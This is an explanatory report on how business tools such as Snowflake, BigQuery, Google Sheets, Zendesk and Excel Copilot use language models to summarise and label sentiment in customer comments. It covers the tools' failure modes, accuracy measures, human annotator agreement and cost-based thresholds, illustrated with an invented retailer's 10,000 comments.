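# Using AI to summarise and score sentiment in business text fields: reliability, failures and checks

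## How business tools apply a language model to text fields

Companies collect a lot of free writing, such as survey comments, support tickets and the notes staff type during calls. The column or box that holds it is called a text field. Spreadsheets, databases and customer-service products now let a user write an instruction in ordinary language and have a language model apply it to a whole field. Two especially common requests are for a summary and for a sentiment label, which shows whether the writer was pleased or displeased.

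A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. Given an instruction and a comment, it builds its answer one small fragment, or token, at a time, picking each from those it computes to be likely. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce two different answers. Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, puts a token at roughly four characters, though this varies by model.

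The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the instruction, the input text and the answer. Snowflake lists windows ranging from 512 tokens for an older sentiment function to 1,000,000 for the largest models it offers. Its functions return an error if the input is too long for the window and cut off any answer that runs past it.

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A retailer has 10,000 customer comments from one quarter in a single table column, and its managers want to know what customers were unhappy about and how many were unhappy. If the comments average 50 words, or about 65 tokens, a typical comment easily fits in every context window on Snowflake's list. The whole column is about 650,000 tokens, which fits in the largest windows but is about five times the capacity of a 128,000-token window.

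### One comment at a time

In row-by-row labelling the model reads each text separately and returns one label for it. Liskowski, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortex AISQL*, a paper by Snowflake's engineers about their own system, write the operation as a mapping:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (ρ(x₁), …, ρ(xₙ))

Here the x's are the texts, ρ is the user's instruction, and each result must come from a fixed list of categories. The system computes every result independently, so the label on comment 4,812 does not depend on comment 4,811. The retailer gets back a column of 10,000 labels. An analyst can sort, filter and count them with normal formulas, and can check any label that looks odd against the comment beside it.

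Snowflake sells a ready-made sentiment function, described in *AI_SENTIMENT*. It labels the whole text "positive", "negative", "neutral", "mixed" or "unknown", and can also label up to ten aspects that the user names, such as cost or waiting time. In one of Snowflake's examples, a diner praises a pizza and its quick arrival but finds it slightly pricey. The function returns mixed overall, positive for quality and waiting time, and negative for cost. The overall label alone would not show the complaint about price.

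Snowflake optimised the function for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,600 words, which is enough for a survey comment but not for the transcript of a long call. The function handles seven languages. When it cannot process a row, it returns NULL, the database marker for a missing value, and by default the query continues without an error message. The retailer should therefore count the missing labels before calculating any percentage. If only 9,300 of 10,000 comments received a label, a percentage of the labelled comments will differ from a percentage of all comments.

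The definitions also leave some labels to judgement. Snowflake defines an aspect as "mixed" when the text mentions it both positively and negatively. In its German example, a shoe buyer calls the customer service friendly but not very helpful, and the function labels service "neutral". A strict reader of Snowflake's definitions would have chosen "mixed". One borderline case does not show the error rate, which a later section covers, but a retailer that counts neutral comments as contented ones would miss this customer's complaint.

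Google Sheets can do the same thing in a spreadsheet. The user types =AI() into a cell with an instruction and a reference to the comment, then copies the formula down the column. Google generates results for only the first 350 selected cells at a time, so the retailer would need 29 rounds and would have to wait for each to finish before selecting the next batch. Google also sets a longer-term limit, and a user who reaches it may have to wait 24 hours.

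The formula usually takes the instruction and the cell range separately. Users who want to draw on cells that are not next to each other can instead join their contents into the instruction, but Sheets then won't prompt them to refresh the label when those cells change. A corrected comment could therefore keep the label for its old wording until someone notices and refreshes it by hand. Users also can't place the function inside another formula, such as an IF that flags every negative comment, so they have to put the label in its own column first. In the file's version history, Google attributes the generated text to the user rather than the model.

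Customer-service software runs the same operation on tickets as they arrive, often without anyone writing an instruction. Zendesk, a widely used example, classifies new tickets by topic, sentiment, language and entities such as product names, according to a description quoted in *Sentiment* by GitLab, a Zendesk customer. *Zendesk Sentiment Analysis* (Osorio, 2026) describes a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, which Zendesk has included in its Professional plans and above since July 2026. Osorio writes for Chattermill, a Zendesk competitor, so the product facts are more reliable than the opinions.

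GitLab has set its test version of Zendesk to update a ticket's sentiment after the latest interaction. This helps agents decide whom to answer first but complicates quarterly reports. A customer who was furious on Monday and satisfied by Friday may appear in Friday's export only as satisfied. To count the customers who had a bad experience, the retailer needs the first label as well as the last.

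The output of a row-by-row operation can also be prose. Zendesk, for example, can summarise a ticket's long history for the agent. Each ticket still gets its own summary, and a reader who doubts it can check it against the ticket.

### A whole column at once

A whole-column summary is a single piece of prose that the model writes about any number of texts. Liskowski and colleagues represent this as (x₁, …, xₙ) → y. The retailer's 10,000 comments become a paragraph or a page, with no label on any individual comment.

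The simplest way to produce one is with a single call to the model. Oracle's *AI Aggregate Function* describes a function that joins the text of all the rows into one long string and sends it to the model once. If the user groups the rows, say by product, the function makes one string and one call for each group. Oracle advises users to keep the number of rows per group reasonable. The retailer's string would be 650,000 tokens long, so the retailer would need either to use one of the models with the largest context windows or to split the rows into groups.

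Snowflake's AI_AGG instead summarises chunks and merges the results. Liskowski and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. **Extract.** The system gathers rows until the next one would exceed a size limit, then asks the model to pull out the key information from that batch. It repeats this down the column.
2. **Combine.** When the notes from the batches grow too large, or when the column is finished, the model merges them into fewer notes. It joins similar points and discards what the engineers call "extraneous information". This step repeats until one set of notes is left.
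3. **Summarise.** A last call turns those notes into prose in a suitable style and tone.

If the limit were 50,000 tokens, the retailer's column would be split into 13 batches. The call that writes the final summary would read only notes merged from the notes on those batches, not the 10,000 comments themselves. This lets the function handle a column of any length, but the notes can omit important details. Suppose 13 customers report that a charger overheats, and each batch contains one of their comments. The complaint is then one of about 770 comments in each batch, so the model may reasonably leave it out of the notes, and no later step can restore it. A person reading the whole column might well have noticed the pattern by the third report.

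The instruction matters because AI_AGG passes it to the model at all three steps. For example, "List every report of a safety problem, however rare" specifies what the model should keep in the extracting step. Snowflake's companion function, AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG, follows the same procedure but accepts no instruction, so users cannot specify what counts as important. Snowflake's *AI_AGG and AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG (General availability)* (2026), the January announcement that both functions had left preview, reports that AI_AGG processes large datasets up to twice as fast as the company's general-purpose row-by-row function. This comparison does not measure whether the summaries are right.

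Google's cloud database, BigQuery, has a similar function, AI.AGG, which was in preview in June 2026. Anchor and Williams (2026), in *Synthesize the big picture and analyze trends with BigQuery's AI.AGG function*, describe the rows it leaves out. It never splits a row between batches, so it may skip one that is larger than the context window. It also skips empty rows, and if the user passes several fields together and any one of them is NULL, it treats the entire row as NULL. A retailer that sends each comment along with the product name would lose every comment whose product name is missing, and the summary would read just as smoothly without them. Anchor and Williams recommend filling such gaps with a stand-in value first.

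Failed calls have a similar effect. Google Cloud's *The AI.AGG function* explains that the function returns a partial result if some calls to the model fail, and returns NULL only if all of them fail or no row is valid. The job statistics show how many rows failed. Whoever runs the query should check that number before passing the summary on, because the managers who receive it cannot find it themselves.

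Numbers in these summaries may also be unreliable. One Google Cloud example uses the function to find the companies mentioned most in a set of news articles, and the output describes Microsoft as "referenced 64 times". Google Cloud's description of the function doesn't include a counting step. The model generated that figure the same way it generated the words around it. Summaries of a whole column can be wrong in the same way about what "most customers" think, which a later section covers.

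The safer way to answer the retailer's question of how many is to combine the two operations, as Anchor and Williams do with a pet shop's products. They ask AI.AGG to propose categories, use a row-by-row function to assign one category to each product, and have the database count the rows, so the model does none of the arithmetic. The list of categories changed slightly between runs, partly because they had reworded the instruction and partly because the model does not always give the same answer. A retailer that wants to compare this quarter with the last should therefore fix its list once and reuse it.

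### Excel before and after September 2026

Microsoft has recently changed how Excel does this, and much of the available advice describes a feature that no longer exists. In 2025 the company began testing =COPILOT(), a worksheet function that took an instruction and a range of cells and returned the model's answer in the grid. It allowed 100 calls every ten minutes, so the retailer would have waited nearly 17 hours at one call per comment, though a single call could cover many comments.

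Microsoft's guidance recommended the function for summarising feedback and classifying sentiment, but only "where deterministic accuracy is not required", and said the same formula could give a different result on recalculation. The function became known for a broader warning. ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* reported that Microsoft told users to avoid it "for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". Microsoft did write those words, but in a line telling users to do numerical calculations with ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE, so the report applied them too broadly. Reproducibility still matters to the retailer, because the share of negative comments is only as reproducible as the labels used to calculate it.

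Microsoft withdrew the COPILOT function from Excel on 14 September 2026, after giving a month's notice in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026). Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* says that results Excel had already calculated remain in old workbooks as cached values (stored copies of the last answer). Once a cell recalculates, the error #NAME? replaces its answer. Anyone who still has such a workbook can keep the results by copying them and pasting them back as plain values before editing anything else.

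The replacement is the Copilot pane, a panel beside the worksheet where the user types a request. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) argues that the pane is not a real replacement, because a person has to read a chat answer and paste it in by hand, whereas a formula recalculates when its inputs change and is visible to anyone who opens the file. The pane can now edit the workbook directly, so the complaint about pasting is out of date, but the loss of a visible, repeatable formula is real. A retailer that uses the pane should save the exact wording of its request alongside the results.

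In July 2026 the pane gained a feature that, according to Microsoft's *Summarize text columns and generate categories with Copilot* (2026), finds themes in a column of free text and tags each entry. Chris Menard Training's *Summarize Text Columns in Excel with Copilot to Categorize Survey Responses* tested it on 25 invented survey answers, asking for the top five themes and a category for every answer. From that single typed request, Copilot added a column of tags and a small table that counted them with COUNTIF, Excel's ordinary counting formula, which is the combination Anchor and Williams recommend. The counts were 7, 6, 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 25, so no answer went missing, and the tags the trainer spot-checked looked right. However, a correct total shows only that every answer has a tag, not that the tags are right, and 25 short answers are an easy test compared with 10,000.

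The models behind the pane are far newer than GPT-4.1 mini, which the old function used. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol as a new choice, and customers in a preview programme can pay by use for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Mistakes found in the old function are therefore poor evidence about the pane. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, a user's choice of model lasts only for the current session, and Copilot goes back to the default model when the user closes Excel. An analyst who labels half the comments on Monday and the rest on Tuesday may use two different models without noticing. Microsoft also now gives a broader warning than it did for the old function. It says that Copilot's explanations are fluent and grammatical but can be inaccurate, and it tells users to verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it.

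### Terms for right and wrong output

Verifying a summary means comparing its statements with the source. A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement presented as if the source supported it when it does not. An omission is something important in the source that the summary leaves out. A faithful summary can still be useless because of what it omits, as the case of the chargers shows.

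Fabrications can be subtle. In an example from Snowflake's *AI_AGG*, the function receives four one-word ratings ("Excellent", "Excellent", "Great" and "Mediocre") and reports "a 4.25/5 overall rating". That is the average if "Excellent" counts as 5, "Great" as 4 and "Mediocre" as 3, but nothing in the data assigns these scores. In a different example from a newer edition of Snowflake's *AI_AGG*, one reviewer complains of terrible ingredients and another would avoid the restaurant, but the summary attributes both remarks to both reviewers.

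Labels call for different measures, and all of them compare the tool's labels with reference labels, which people assign under written rules. Accuracy is the share of all labels that match. Precision is the share of the comments the tool marked negative that really are negative. Recall is the share of the really negative comments that the tool marked. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high:

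F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 comments are actually negative. The tool marks 1,800 comments as negative, 1,500 of them correctly. Its precision is 1,500 out of 1,800, or 83%, its recall is 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%, and its F1 is 0.79. It makes 800 mistakes in all, 300 false alarms and 500 missed negative comments, so it is 92% accurate at telling negative comments from the rest. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that never marked anything as negative would be 80% accurate on the same comments, with a recall of zero.

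## Setting the question, the labels and the tolerable error

The retailer can use its comments for several purposes, and a tool good enough for one may be useless for another. Before running any tool, the retailer should write down which decision the output will inform, what each label means, how closely two people agree when they apply the labels, and how much error is acceptable for that decision. If it writes these notes afterwards, it will be tempted to fit them to the tool's output.

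### What an error costs

Errors matter least when the model is used to browse for themes. If it reports a theme that isn't there, an analyst loses a few minutes reading the comments behind it. Missing a real theme is worse, because nobody knows to look for it. Analysts can therefore use browsing to find possible problems, but not to rule them out.

A monthly trend can tolerate many wrong labels as long as the tool makes mistakes at a steady rate. The tool in the earlier example caught 75% of the negative comments and wrongly marked 300 of the 8,000 others, so it reported 18% negative when the truth was 20%. If the true share rose to 25%, the same tool would report about 21.6%. The rise would look smaller than it was, but managers would still see it. If customers are no unhappier but the vendor switches to a model that catches 85% of negative comments, the reported share rises from 18% to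 20%, and managers wrongly conclude that service has declined.

When the labels decide which complaints staff read first, a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time, but a miss can leave a customer with an overheating charger waiting in the ordinary queue. Because urgent complaints are rare, the retailer needs to know the recall rather than the overall accuracy.

Judging a named person or a single case is the most dangerous use, because the errors don't average out. Suppose 30 comments mention one delivery driver and none of them is negative. If a tool wrongly marks 3.75% of such comments as negative, as the one above does, and its errors are independent, it has about a 68% chance of marking at least one of the 30, so the driver's manager would probably see a complaint that no customer made. Microsoft's advice to verify whatever Copilot creates applies to all four uses, but here it means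 a person reads every comment before anyone decides on discipline, pay or a refund.

### What "negative" means

The managers asked how many customers were unhappy. Three invented comments show how much the answer depends on the definition.

1. "Lovely lamp, but it arrived nine days late in a crushed box."
2. "Thank you for all your help. Might someone kindly look into my refund? This is my fourth message."
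3. "The left earbud stopped charging after two weeks."

The lamp comment is mixed. Under the labelling rules for Arabic financial reports in *SAHM* (2026), a text is positive or negative if that side makes up more than 60% of the important content, and neutral otherwise. The label still depends on how a reader counts the points. The comment is two-thirds negative if the lamp, the lateness and the box count as three points, but evenly split, and so neutral, if the lateness and the box count as one point about delivery.

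Asking about one thing at a time works better, as with Snowflake's aspect labels. Under the guidelines in *YASO* (2020), a collection of labelled reviews, annotators judge only the sentiment towards a marked item and choose positive, negative, mixed or none. The lamp then gets a positive label and the delivery a negative one. The retailer still has to decide what belongs under each heading. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the online furniture seller Wayfair that can group shipping speed and packaging condition under delivery.

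The refund comment is a polite complaint. *Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), a study of Chinese dialogue, uses two labels for such cases, one for the feeling expressed openly and one for the feeling implied in context. By its definitions, the thanks are openly positive, while a fourth message about the same refund implies dissatisfaction. A retailer looking for unhappy customers needs the implied label, but it should ask readers for some evidence, such as repeated contact or a broken promise. Otherwise they'll find hidden anger in ordinary questions.

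Published rules conflict on the earbud example, where the customer reports a fault but expresses no feeling. *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) treats purely factual statements as neutral, whereas *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare* (2024) labels harmful facts negative even when the speaker shows no emotion. Jia and SungChu (2020), in *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls*, use a rule that is more useful for a business. They count a bad fact as negative if another party caused it, as in "I never received my card", but not a caller's report that his wife has died and that he needs to remove her from his dependants. They wanted to find faults the company could fix, which is close to the retailer's aim.

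The retailer might therefore write: "Mark a comment negative if the writer reports a problem with something we sold or did, whatever its tone and whatever else it praises. Record separately whether the problem concerns the product, delivery or service." Under this rule all three comments are negative. A reader who went by overall tone could reasonably mark none of them negative, so two departments could publish very different figures from the same comments without either making a mistake.

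The rule should also say whose feelings count. Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, give the example "I love apples, but Tom dislikes them", which is positive if only the writer's feelings count and mixed if Tom's do too. The retailer will see similar comments because customers often write on behalf of a partner or a child. The model and the human readers should work from the same written rule.

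### How far people agree

Even with a written rule, careful readers will label some comments differently. Kappa measures how often two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of comments on which the readers agree. The chance term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each reader assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

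Suppose two of the retailer's staff label 200 comments. They agree that 36 are negative and 144 are not. They disagree on the other 20, and each labels 10 of those negative. They agree on 180 of 200, so pₒ is 0.90. Each has labelled 46 comments negative, or 23%, so pₑ is 0.23 × 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.646. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or about 0.72.

This limits how finely the retailer can measure any tool. If one reader's labels are the reference and the other reader is scored as if they were the tool, precision and recall are both 36 out of 46, or 78%, and F1 is 0.78. The tool in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.79. Nobody could tell from these labels whether the tool was worse than a careful member of staff or slightly better.

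Kappa can fall sharply when a label is rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose the two readers were looking for urgent complaints, and both flagged the same 4 comments, each flagged 10 that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 176. They would agree on 90% of comments, but kappa would be only 0.23. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, saw the same effect when they labelled political texts for 14 yes-or-no questions. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", they agreed on more than 85% of texts but scored below 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure to kappa that can handle more than two readers. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret on its own. For example, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports that two people with no written definitions agreed 70% to 80% of the time on sentiment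 and emotion labels, which could be good or close to chance depending on how common each label was.

Recent measurements of human agreement vary widely:

- Farez Ochoa, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures*, had two people sort 1,299 short TikTok comments into positive, negative and neutral under a set framework. They agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.90.
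- *Why We Feel What We Feel* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.89 for three experts who labelled emotions in 2,400 online shopping reviews.
- *Interaction Analysis by Humans and AI* (2025) gives kappas of 0.56 to 0.68 between people labelling sentiment in meetings and interviews.
- El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, found a kappa of only 0.24 on one set of English sentiment examples, where two experienced language researchers gave the same label 62.5% of the time. They used fewer than 50 examples, so that figure is rough.

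The retailer's data is most like short comments and shopping reviews, so its staff may well do better than 0.72. The retailer should still measure its own figure, because the range is too wide to use anyone else's.

People often disagree about whether a text is neutral. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, asked linguistics students whether sentences from TED talks expressed any evaluation, and agreement was low (alpha = 0.38). The students had trained for a semester, but English was not their first language. Readers also differ in how readily they use a label. Barz, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Disagreement*, gave three people detailed guidelines and regular feedback, yet one marked anger in 269 of 2,199 activist tweets and another in only 55.

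Evidence is mixed on whether better rules improve agreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague rule with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement between the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But they were relabelling texts they had already seen, using a rule they had revised themselves. Äyräväinen and colleagues ran a fairer test, giving detailed instructions to one group of 53 paid online workers and minimal instructions to another. On 252 deliberately ambiguous sentences, agreement (alpha) was 0.50 with the detailed instructions and 0.59 with the minimal ones. Many workers fell back on simple habits whatever their instructions. The retailer should probably keep its rule short, choose readers who already handle complaints, and test each revision on comments those readers haven't seen.

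### When disagreement is information

The usual way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote or, as in *SAHM*, a decision by another expert. This makes sense when one reader has made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors caused by carelessness or misread instructions from real differences in how people understand a text, and argues against trying to eliminate those differences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly separates what a reader believes the right label to be from how consistently the reader applies that belief. The retailer can tell inconsistency from a real difference in understanding by showing some of the comments to the same readers again a week later. Readers who change their own labels are being inconsistent, but if two readers disagree and each repeats their earlier label, they probably understand the comment or the rule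 differently.

A single agreement score can't show which of these has happened. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined three people's labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway and found that one of them had named an emotion in only 184. Much of the apparent disagreement came from missing labels. The retailer's form should therefore include a "cannot tell" option, so that a blank always means an unread comment.

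The retailer's example has the same weakness. If one reader had labelled all 20 disputed comments negative, instead of each reader labelling 10 of them negative, kappa would still be about 0.72. But it would be obvious that one reader was stricter than the other, and a clearer rule might fix that. Someone should read the disputed comments before averaging the labels.

Some comments will stay ambiguous under any rule. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, once counting every ambiguous text as "no" and once counting them all as "yes". If all 20 disputed comments are ambiguous, the negative share lies between 18% and 28%, whereas either reader alone would have reported 23%. A manager who sees the range is less likely to treat 23% as exact. Each comment still needs a single answer for routing, and the cautious choice is to treat a complaint as urgent if either reader does.

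Leaving disputed comments out of a test makes any tool look more accurate. Farez Ochoa and colleagues scored two AI models only on comments where both people labelling them agreed, and *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of news about political pressure on the US central bank, warns that this kind of selection inflates accuracy. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed with each other most, AI models matched a third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% of the time when they did not.

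### Fixing the threshold in advance

General thresholds for agreement are little help with the retailer's decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 acceptable. *A majority voting framework for reliable sentiment analysis of product reviews* uses a stricter scale for alpha, where 0.80 is adequate for most purposes and 0.67 to 0.80 only for exploratory work. The retailer's 0.72 would pass the first threshold but fall short of 0.80 on the second scale, and neither reflects the consequences of a mistake.

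For urgent complaints the retailer can work out a threshold from its own costs. Suppose missing one costs £150 on average, in refunds and lost custom, and having someone read a comment costs £1. If p is the chance that a comment is urgent, reading it pays whenever

p × £150 > £1, or p > 1/150, which is about 0.7%.

Missing one urgent comment is as bad as reading 150 comments unnecessarily, so staff should read a comment even if it is very unlikely to be urgent. A tool that flags too many comments is therefore better than one that flags only those that are probably urgent.

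Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comments are urgent. Reading everything costs £10,000, and reading nothing costs £15,000 in missed complaints. A tool that flags 600 comments, including 80 of the urgent ones, cuts the total to £3,600 (£600 for reading and £3,000 for the 20 it missed). Only 0.2% of the unflagged comments are urgent, so reading them would cost more than it saves. If the 600 flagged comments included only 30 urgent ones, about 0.74% of the unflagged comments would be urgent. The retailer would then do better to read all the unflagged comments as well, so the tool would save it nothing.

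If £3,600 is the most the retailer will accept, it can write its pass mark as "flags no more than 600 comments and catches at least 80% of the urgent ones". A later section covers how many hand-labelled comments are needed to test this.

The calculation assumes that staff recognise every urgent complaint they read. If they recognise only four in five, the threshold rises to about 0.8%. The £150 is also an average, and a charger that starts a fire could cost far more. The retailer may reasonably decide to have a person read every comment that mentions heat, smoke or injury, whatever label the tool gives it.

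Measuring a trend requires a different pass mark. If managers would act on a rise of three percentage points, the retailer can require that running the tool twice on the same comments changes the negative share by less than one point. It should also decide now what to do if the tool fails, such as going back to reading a sample by hand, because rejecting the tool will be harder once managers have seen a finished chart.

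## Sentiment labels on single comments

Once the retailer has written down its rule and pass mark, it can start labelling. Current models label clear comments correctly about 95% of the time, but they do worse on mixed and borderline ones. Knowing how a model turns a comment into a label makes some of the mistakes easier to predict.

### From comment to label

The model receives a prompt, which is the instruction followed by the comment. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) used a two-sentence prompt that asked the model to classify a review as positive or negative and to answer with a single word. The retailer's prompt would be longer because it has to include the rule for what counts as negative and the list of allowed labels.

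The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. If each label starts with a different token, a program can compare those probabilities and take the label with the highest one. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, point out a weakness in this method. After a vague prompt, the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.02% and "negative" 0.01% because it is far more likely to write something else, such as a description of the product. The program will still return "positive", but the choice is close to random.

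Longer labels need an extra step. On a five-point scale, "very positive" and "very negative" are opposites that begin with the same token. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, describe a way to handle this, which is to multiply the probabilities along the path to each label:

P(label) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

At each step, the calculation ignores tokens that can't lead to an allowed label and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

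A tool that picks the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely label. Suppose it is labelling the invented comment "Brilliant. Third broken lamp in a row." and the first token is "very" with a probability of 45%, "negative" with 40%, "neutral" with 10% and "positive" with 5%. After "very", suppose "negative" has 80% and "positive" has 20%, because the comment includes the word "Brilliant". The tool would choose "very negative", which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.80, or 36%, even though plain "negative" has 40%. This rarely matters in practice. Picking the most likely token at each step and picking the most likely whole label both averaged 72.3% accuracy when Cook and Song compared them across nine open models and five classification tasks, one of which was sentiment.

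Business tools usually hide these steps and return only the label. The probabilities can also serve as confidence scores, which a later section covers.

The wording of the labels affects the result, because the model has learned much more about how people use words like "negative" than about an arbitrary code. When Cook and Song replaced the label names with single letters, accuracy fell by three to six percentage points on average. The retailer should ask for "negative" rather than "N" or "Code 2", and convert the labels to codes afterwards if its database needs them.

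### Word lists and smaller trained models

The older way to score sentiment uses a list that assigns points to words, perhaps two for "lovely" and minus two for "broken", and a program totals the points for each comment. This costs almost nothing, gives the same comment the same score every time and lets anyone see which words produced it. But it fails on two of the retailer's example comments. The polite fourth request for a refund scores well because it contains "thank" and "help", and the complaint about an earbud that stopped charging may score zero because it has no emotional words.

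A smaller language model can instead learn the task from examples that people have labelled. It converts each comment into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score for each label. Training adjusts the model so that its highest scores match the human labels. Without that training, such models do about as well as guessing. *BTZSC* (2026) reports that an untrained BERT-large averaged 45% across the two labels on Amazon reviews and 55% on film reviews, where guessing would average 50%.

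A few hundred examples can be enough to make a useful model. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, built a test from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. A small Nepali model called NepBERTa reached an F1 of 0.83 after training on 224 labelled sentences and 0.88 after training on 2,235. Claude Opus 5.5, a large general-purpose model, scored 0.90 with no training examples, and its lead was too small to rule out chance. (These scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each label and so gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.)

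A retailer that already has a couple of thousand labelled comments could therefore train a small model and run it cheaply on its own computers. But it would have to relabel the comments and retrain the model if it changed its definition of "negative", whereas a user of a large model only has to edit the prompt.

*Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) puts accuracy on English film reviews at about 82% for early methods that learned from word counts, 94% to 97% for small trained models, and 97% to 98% for large language models. Film reviews are unusually well studied, though, and most people who write one have a clear opinion.

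### Overall and aspect labels

Aspect-based sentiment is the general name for labelling each topic separately, as Snowflake does. In "The jumper is beautifully made, but £95 is too much for it", quality is positive and price is negative, while the overall label would be "mixed".

Snowflake's sentiment function labels a topic "unknown" if the comment doesn't mention it, according to *感情の抽出*, the Japanese edition of the function's guide. The retailer's percentages therefore depend on whether it counts the unknowns. Suppose 1,200 of its 10,000 comments mention price, and 700 of those complain about it. Then 58% of the customers who mentioned price were unhappy with it, but they make up only 7% of everyone who commented. Both figures are correct, so a chart should state which one it shows.

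The model has to find which aspects a comment mentions and judge the sentiment towards each. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) scores these tasks separately on 1,000 course reviews. GPT-5.4 and three other models judged the sentiment correctly for 63% to 66% of the aspects they had correctly found, but their F1 for finding the aspects was only 0.24 to 0.27. The reviews were synthetic and the models had to follow a strict output format, so the retailer may do much better. Naming a few aspects that are easy to tell apart, such as price, quality and delivery, would probably help more than a long list of overlapping ones.

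### How accurate the labels are

Snowflake published an accuracy table for its sentiment function in mid-2025. The function scored 0.83 on overall sentiment, compared with 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On one test of aspect labels it scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4.1 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions AI_SENTIMENT (General availability)* (2025) describes this as "significantly outperforming popular alternatives". But on a second aspect test, covering seven languages, the function scored 0.81 and Mistral Large 2, a general model, scored 0.80. Snowflake ran these tests on its own product, and the rival models are now old, so the table is poor evidence for choosing a tool today.

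Two tests from 2026 cover newer models. Rajiv and colleagues took 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews from Amazon, counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. Baral and colleagues had two people label each Nepali sentence independently and kept only the sentences where both agreed on the direction of the sentiment. The table below shows the most accurate general-purpose model in each test beside a smaller one.

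| Test | Labels | General-purpose model | Smaller model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French reviews | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.8% | mDeBERTa, 92.2% | Rajiv and colleagues |
| Japanese reviews | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.2% | mDeBERTa, 88.4% | Rajiv and colleagues |
| Nepali tweets | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.1% | NepBERTa, 89.1% | Baral and colleagues |
| Nepali tweets | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 82.4% | NepBERTa, 83.0% | Baral and colleagues |

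Accuracy falls as the number of labels rises, although the languages and kinds of text also differ. Claude and NepBERTa tied on accuracy on the five-point scale, but Claude's macro-F1 was 0.75 and NepBERTa's was 0.64, because Claude was much better at recognising the rare sentences that were strongly positive or strongly negative. NepBERTa's training data included only 14 sentences that both annotators had labelled strongly negative. A retailer looking for its angriest customers would care more about how well a model recognises strongly negative comments than about its overall accuracy.

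The retailer should expect lower scores on its own comments, because both tests left out hard cases that a real column of comments includes. One left out three-star reviews, which are often mixed. In the other, Baral and colleagues removed 1,704 of the 4,943 sentences that both people had placed on the scale, about a third, because the two disagreed on the direction.

Much of the advice about sentiment labelling still reflects a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025). In that study, ChatGPT reached 97% of a smaller trained model's accuracy on simple positive-or-negative tasks, but on five-point ratings of Yelp reviews it scored 52.4% and the trained model 65.6%.

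Large models have since mostly closed that gap, at least where labelled examples are scarce. A retailer with thousands of examples for every label might still get better results from a small model trained on them. Finer scales remain harder to label.

### What current models mostly get right

Polite complaints used to be a serious problem. mDeBERTa, the smaller model in the Japanese test, wrongly marked 39 of 250 negative reviews as positive, and nearly all of them softened the complaint with phrases such as "The design is good, but". The model checks how well a text supports the sentence "The sentiment is negative", and a polite complaint contains few words that do. The three large models that Rajiv and colleagues tested got 82% to 85% of the same 39 reviews right. The retailer's polite customer with the missing refund is therefore less likely to be missed than a few years ago, especially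 if the prompt says that repeated contact counts as a problem.

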